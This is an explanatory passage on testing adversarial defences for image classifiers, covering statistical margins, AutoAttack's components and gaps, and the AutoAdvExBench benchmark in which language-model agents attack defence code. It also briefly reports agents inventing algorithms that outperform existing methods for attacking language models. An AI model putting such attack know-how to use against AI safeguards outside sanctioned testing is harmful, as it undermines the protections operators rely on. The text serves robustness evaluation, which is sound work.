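If two systems are tested on different sets of 512 images, the margin for the difference between their scores is about 6 points. If both are tested on the same images, the margin is usually smaller, because images on which they agree don't affect the difference. Suppose system A survives the attack on 30 images where B fails, and B survives on 10 where A fails. The difference is 20 images, or 3.9 points, with a margin of about 2.4 points. A is probably better, even though the margins around the separate scores overlap.

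Lin and colleagues report their results for web agents in this way. On 60 pages, a diffusion purifier scored 87.5% with its mask and 84.2% without it. Each score has a confidence interval at least 15 points wide, but the interval for the difference is narrower, from −1.7 to 9.2 points. Because that interval includes zero, the test doesn't show that the mask helps.

A weak attack can only make a robustness figure too high, whereas sampling error can shift it in either direction. The error from a weak attack can also be much larger. DiffPure's figure fell by about 25 points under better attacks, far more than the original test's margin of error.

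### What AutoAttack and RobustBench leave out

Standardized tests remove many of the choices that make figures hard to compare. RobustBench fixes the dataset, norm and budget, and uses AutoAttack for every entry. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Its four parts are:

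- an automatically tuned version of PGD that raises the usual classification loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss based on the gaps between class scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack works well for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. Scionis and colleagues built a larger set of attacks and allowed it up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. They tested it on 13 classifiers they had not used to design it. At the standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more than the new set did. Under L2, however, the new set lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%.

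Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, so a preprocessor that uses rounding leaves only Square Attack effective. A random preprocessor can also make the attacks stop too early. Researchers can add BPDA and EOT, as *DRIFT* did for JPEG, but they must then choose BPDA's differentiable approximation and the number of random draws for EOT. The result is no longer fully standardized, even if they still report it as AutoAttack accuracy.

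The newer method doesn't solve this. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that all its attacks use gradients, so it does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients or have non-differentiable parts. Most preprocessors still need to be tested with an attack designed for the particular system.

### Attacks by AI agents

Designing such an attack used to take an expert's time and brought little reward. Carlini and colleagues note in the AutoAdvExBench paper that researchers typically don't regard breaking one defence as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more defences at once. Many defences have therefore probably never faced an independent attack, and the lack of a published break is only weak evidence that they are robust.

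AutoAdvExBench measures how well language models can attack defences. The model receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and an attack budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST), and must produce attacked images. The March 2025 version contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten for a course. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the code for only 46. This is another problem for readers, because a defence is hard to test if its code does not run.

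The agent has to run the defence, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step attack, and extend that to a multi-step attack. The best agent in the March 2025 version completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences respectively, so most of its failures came before the attack stages. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions missing from that version.

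Results improved within months. In the version published at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Carlini and colleagues report that the best combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the course defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Current agents would probably break a larger share. Agents can also invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that developed algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

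The benchmark crudely counts a defence as broken if its robust accuracy is less than half its clean accuracy. DiffPure, with 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy in Li and colleagues' test, would narrowly avoid this label, even though its original robustness figure was far too high. A defence with 80% clean accuracy and a correctly reported 30% robust accuracy would count as broken. Carlini and colleagues also caution that some of their implementations are simplified or poorly tuned, so a successful attack on one is not conclusive evidence against the method.

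Even so, attacks are cheap enough that readers can reasonably expect the developers of a new preprocessor to let several agents attack it before they publish, and to release the attacked images and code. In the 2025 tests, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and one graphics card could run all 75 in one to two and a half days. If an agent succeeds within the budget, anyone can confirm the errors by running the images through the system. If it fails, readers need to know how far it got, because an agent that never obtained a useful gradient has barely tested the defence.
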